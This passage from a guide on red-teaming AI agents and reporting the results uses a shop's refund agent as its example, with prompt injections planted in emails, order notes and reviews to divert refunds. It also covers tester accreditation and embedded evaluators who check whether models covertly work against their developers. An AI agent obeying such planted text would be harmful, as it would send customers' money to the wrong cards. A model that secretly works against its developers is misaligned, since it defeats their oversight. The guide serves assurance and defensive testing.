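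The shop also needs to repeat its red-teaming from time to time, even if its agent hasn't changed, because attackers improve. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents that shared notes while searching for injections. Every target they tested, including four versions of Gemini, became less resistant as the attacking model became more capable. Fewer than 1% of the attacks that people wrote for the public IPI Arena contest had succeeded against recent Gemini models. If the shop's risk acceptance expired after six months, the shop would have to repeat the search with a newer attacker.

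## Reporting the results and having them checked by outsiders

A bank, an insurer or a large business customer may ask the shop for evidence that the refund agent is safe before relying on it. None of them watched the test, so they can judge only from the shop's written record and the word of any outsider who checked it.

### From test results to an argument

An assurance argument connects a claim about the system to the evidence for it. It also states when the claim stops holding. For diverted refunds, the shop's argument could be:

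| Part | The shop's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | No text in an email, order note or review can cause a refund to a card that did not pay for the order |
| Argument | The payment system compares the two card numbers and rejects a mismatch, and the agent has no other way to move money |
| Evidence | The payment system rejected all 50 such refunds when testers told the agent to make them, and 1,500 adaptive attacks caused none |
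| Lapses | When the payment rules or the agent's tools change, or after six months |

People often leave out the argument. Without it, 1,500 failed attacks show only that one attacker failed, which can't justify the word "no" in the claim. The card check justifies it, and the attacks test whether the shop has overlooked another route. The argument also determines when the claim lapses. This claim would still hold if the shop changed models, because the card check works the same way whatever the model does, but a claim that rested on the model's training would lapse immediately.

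Apollo Research is using a larger argument of this kind at OpenAI, where it is assessing whether models covertly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its four claims: training did not encourage such behaviour, strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about internal use depends heavily on the one about detection, because a record with no attempts would be very weak evidence if OpenAI's monitors couldn't spot them.

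### What the report should contain

Red-team tests are good at finding weaknesses, but Bousetouane argues that without standard scoring and links to the evidence, teams struggle to compare the results across versions and releases. His company makes a tool for producing such reports, but the problem is real. A reader needs at least the following, shown here with invented results for the refund agent after its fixes:

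| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| System and date | Version 14, with its model version, instructions, tools and filters, tested 16–20 November 2026 |
| Threat model | A dishonest customer or an outsider, who controls one email, order note or review per attempt |
| Attacker and access | An untrained search using an open model, which saw the customer's request, the tool calls and the replies |
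| Attempts | 960 in the coverage grid and 7,908 in adaptive searches, plus 310 invalid ones |
| Judge accuracy | A program checked payments and records. A model judge read emails, catching 90% of 100 known breaches and clearing 97% of 500 failed attacks. A person read every run it flagged |
| ASR@k in the searches | 0 of 18 scenarios at one attempt, 1 at ten, 2 at 100 and 3 at 500 |
| Coverage | Attempted 96 of 108 cells (89%), with a success in 2 (2%), down from 9 before the fixes |
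| Fixes | Refunds only to the original card, and a cap of $100 per account in 90 days without approval |
| Residual risk | Undue refunds of up to $950 if ten customers try, accepted by the head of finance until 20 May 2027. Staff send any email with a link, because the attacker refused to write 12 kinds of fraudulent-email attack |

The shop should name the three scenarios in which the agent failed, because a count alone doesn't distinguish a late refund from a leaked address. It should also attach a few randomly chosen trajectories, as the EU code requires of model providers. Readers who see that half the planted reviews were nonsense will understand that the attacks' low success rate may not mean the agent is secure.

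### Two statements about the same test

Few people will read the whole report, so the shop also needs a short version. It might write:

> Our refund agent has passed red-teaming.

Or it might write:

> On 16–20 November 2026 we tested version 14 of our refund agent. An automated attacker made 1,500 attempts to divert a refund to another card, and none worked. It wrote one email, order note or review at a time and revised it after seeing what the agent did. Our testers also told the agent to make 50 refunds to another card, and the payment system rejected them all. We did not test attacks that use stolen staff logins. This result lapses on 20 May 2027, or earlier if we change the agent's tools or the payment rules.

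An article in Corporate Compliance Insights describes managers who see a passing result, assume that someone has dealt with the risk, and never ask "what exactly passed?" They can't find out from the first statement. An agent that falls for one attack in 100 would probably resist ten attempts but almost certainly fail at least once in 500, yet the shop could report a pass after only ten. The shop could also have used a list of old attacks that every recent model resists.

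The longer statement is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. A bank can check whether the shop still runs version 14, hire someone to repeat the attack, or ask to see the 50 rejected refunds. The longer statement also claims much less than the shorter one. A reader who cares about leaked addresses will notice that they aren't mentioned, and can ask about them.

### Accredited testers

The shop wrote both statements about its own product. An outside tester can confirm the result, bring a different method, or supply skills the shop lacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists roughly these three benefits of third-party assessment. But the shop first has to find a competent tester. Singapore's Economic Development Board reports that businesses struggle to find one because there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm (EDB, 2026).

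Singapore accredits AI testing firms through the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP), which the AI Verify Foundation launched on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne lists five firms accredited so far: Resaro, Vulcan, Knovel Engineering, AIDX Tech and the Singapore arm of PwC. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, the foundation checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit for language-model applications. It also considers the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm has to apply again.

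The foundation says accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification that AI systems are completely safe". An accredited firm's assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time. It does not cover later changes to the system, newly emerging risks, or problems that come from connecting the system to other companies' software. The last exclusion is a large one for the refund agent, which depends on an outside payment system. The buyer remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

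AsiaOne reports that firms receive accreditation for specific testing skills, not for every type of AI system. The shop should therefore ask whether a firm's accreditation covers agents. IMDA launched its kit for testing agents on the same day that the first firms received accreditation, so the foundation may have judged them mainly on how they test applications that produce text.

CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, has a scheme closer to red-teaming, called the Security Testing of AI accreditation. According to *Testing the testers*, published by Compare the Cloud, it assesses a firm's expertise, methods, tools and quality controls, and the standard of evidence behind its conclusions. The scope includes memory, tools, data sources and any downstream system that the AI's output can influence, so it would cover both a courier remark and the payment system.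 Applicants must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing, in which hired testers break into a client's systems, or apply for it at the same time.

A CREST firm should be good at finding a path from a gift message to the outgoing mail server. AI TAP's criteria are broader because the Starter Kit also covers invented facts and bias. A shop worried about wrong answers to honest customers might therefore prefer an AI TAP firm. Both schemes accredit the tester, so neither certifies the refund agent itself.

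### What happened when testers met real applications

AI TAP grew partly out of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the foundation launched in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport chatbot, a tool for summarising medical reports and an anti-money-laundering assistant. Only three of the applications used a language model to run an agent's workflow.

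The AI Verify Foundation found that deciding what to test took so long that little time remained for testing. Many of the 17 projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers ran only a few hundred cases. An application that passed 300 randomly chosen tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. Seven of the projects included red-teaming. Sixteen of the applications were already in use, seven of them with a limited group, so most of these outside tests came too late to inform the first release.

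Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. In five, confidentiality, privacy or security rules restricted what the tester could see, in some cases even the standing instructions or the application itself. By contrast, the testing firm Advai learned how each step of a fact-checking service's workflow passed work to the next, and used this to refine its attacks. An outside tester of the refund agent would also benefit from knowing that gift messages become order notes.

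The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot is evidence about how testing works in practice, not about how safe the applications were. An error in the pilot's report is also a good reason to check testers' calculations. In a guest article, a co-founder of one testing firm writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. But 10,000 independent prompts would have only a 63% chance of catching it at least once, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000.

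Participants asked for a way to accredit testers and for common standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. All five firms that AI TAP first accredited had taken part, as is natural in such a small market, so they helped to shape the norms by which the foundation now judges them.

### Assessors inside the AI developers

The largest AI developers have begun letting outside assessors work inside the company to study its models and safety practices. These assessors will not test other businesses' agents, such as one that handles a shop's refunds, but their contracts are the best public examples of what an outside assessor can be allowed to see and say.

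Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because incidents such as the Hugging Face breach arose earlier in development. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Under publication terms quoted by Dmytro Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions.

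OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. The details differ between assessors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show.

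| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| What the developer can keep out | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
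| What the assessor can still publish | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions limit its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will give its complete findings, including what the public can't see, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company.

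Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

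The first results from Anthropic show how much redaction can matter. METR wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under broader terms than those in the table, with Anthropic allowed to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where evidence is missing, though they still can't check the reasoning. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier exercise with four developers, almost nothing important to the conclusions was redacted.

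### Are outside checks worth having?

A tester who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient with the client. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Refusing payment, as Transluce does at OpenAI, removes only part of the problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some with close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

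The best reply to Gyges's point about access is what METR has published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please its host would probably have left that out. But the disagreement was mild, and it doesn't show what would happen if an assessor's finding threatened a major release. Gyges's point has no good answer while the arrangements stay voluntary.

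The refund shop can do better cheaply by paying a fixed fee in advance, letting the bank choose the tester, and having the tester send the report to the bank and the shop at the same time.

Comparing reports is harder. If one tester breaks an agent in 17% of scenarios and another breaks a different agent in 5%, the second agent may be safer or the second tester may be worse. Common formats will help by making differences between tests visible, but they won't remove those differences. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and the international network of AI safety institutes published guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). A bank choosing between two refund agents should have one tester attack both, using the same attacker, goals and number of attempts.

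Publishing results can also help attackers. Anthropic gives this as one reason for showing evaluators information that it won't publish, and some testers in the Singapore pilot did not want to reveal their red-teaming methods. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication.

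This is a good reason to withhold the wording of an attack that still works, but not success rates, coverage or the threat model. A report that order notes caused undue refunds in version 13 is very useful to a bank but of little use to a fraudster. The shop could publish the summary, show the bank the full report under a confidentiality agreement, and restrict the attack texts to its developers and testers. Any delay should have an end date, say 90 days, so that the shop can't avoid disclosing a problem by leaving it unfixed.

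### Ten questions for someone reading a red-team report

1. **Is the tested system the one now in use?** Compare the model version, instructions, tools and filters.
2. **What could the attacker write, see and know?** A test through customers' emails says little about product reviews.
3. **Did the attacker adapt, and how many attempts did it get?** Give little weight to results from a fixed list.
4. **Could the failed attacks have worked?** The agent must have read the planted text, and the attacking model must not have refused to write it.
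5. **Who decided what counted as a success, and how often were they wrong?** If a model judge flagged nothing at all, ask whether it catches known breaches.
6. **What happened in the worst scenario?** Ask for this result even if the average looks good.
7. **What did nobody test?** Look for missing channels, goals and techniques, and for honest customers whose requests go wrong.
8. **Did anyone attack the system afresh after the fixes?** A rerun of the old attacks is not enough.
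9. **Who chose and paid the tester, and what could the company remove or delay?** A report with no answer may have lost its worst finding.
10. **What could still go wrong, who accepted that risk, and when does the report lapse?** If the person who accepted it also built the agent, ask for a second opinion.
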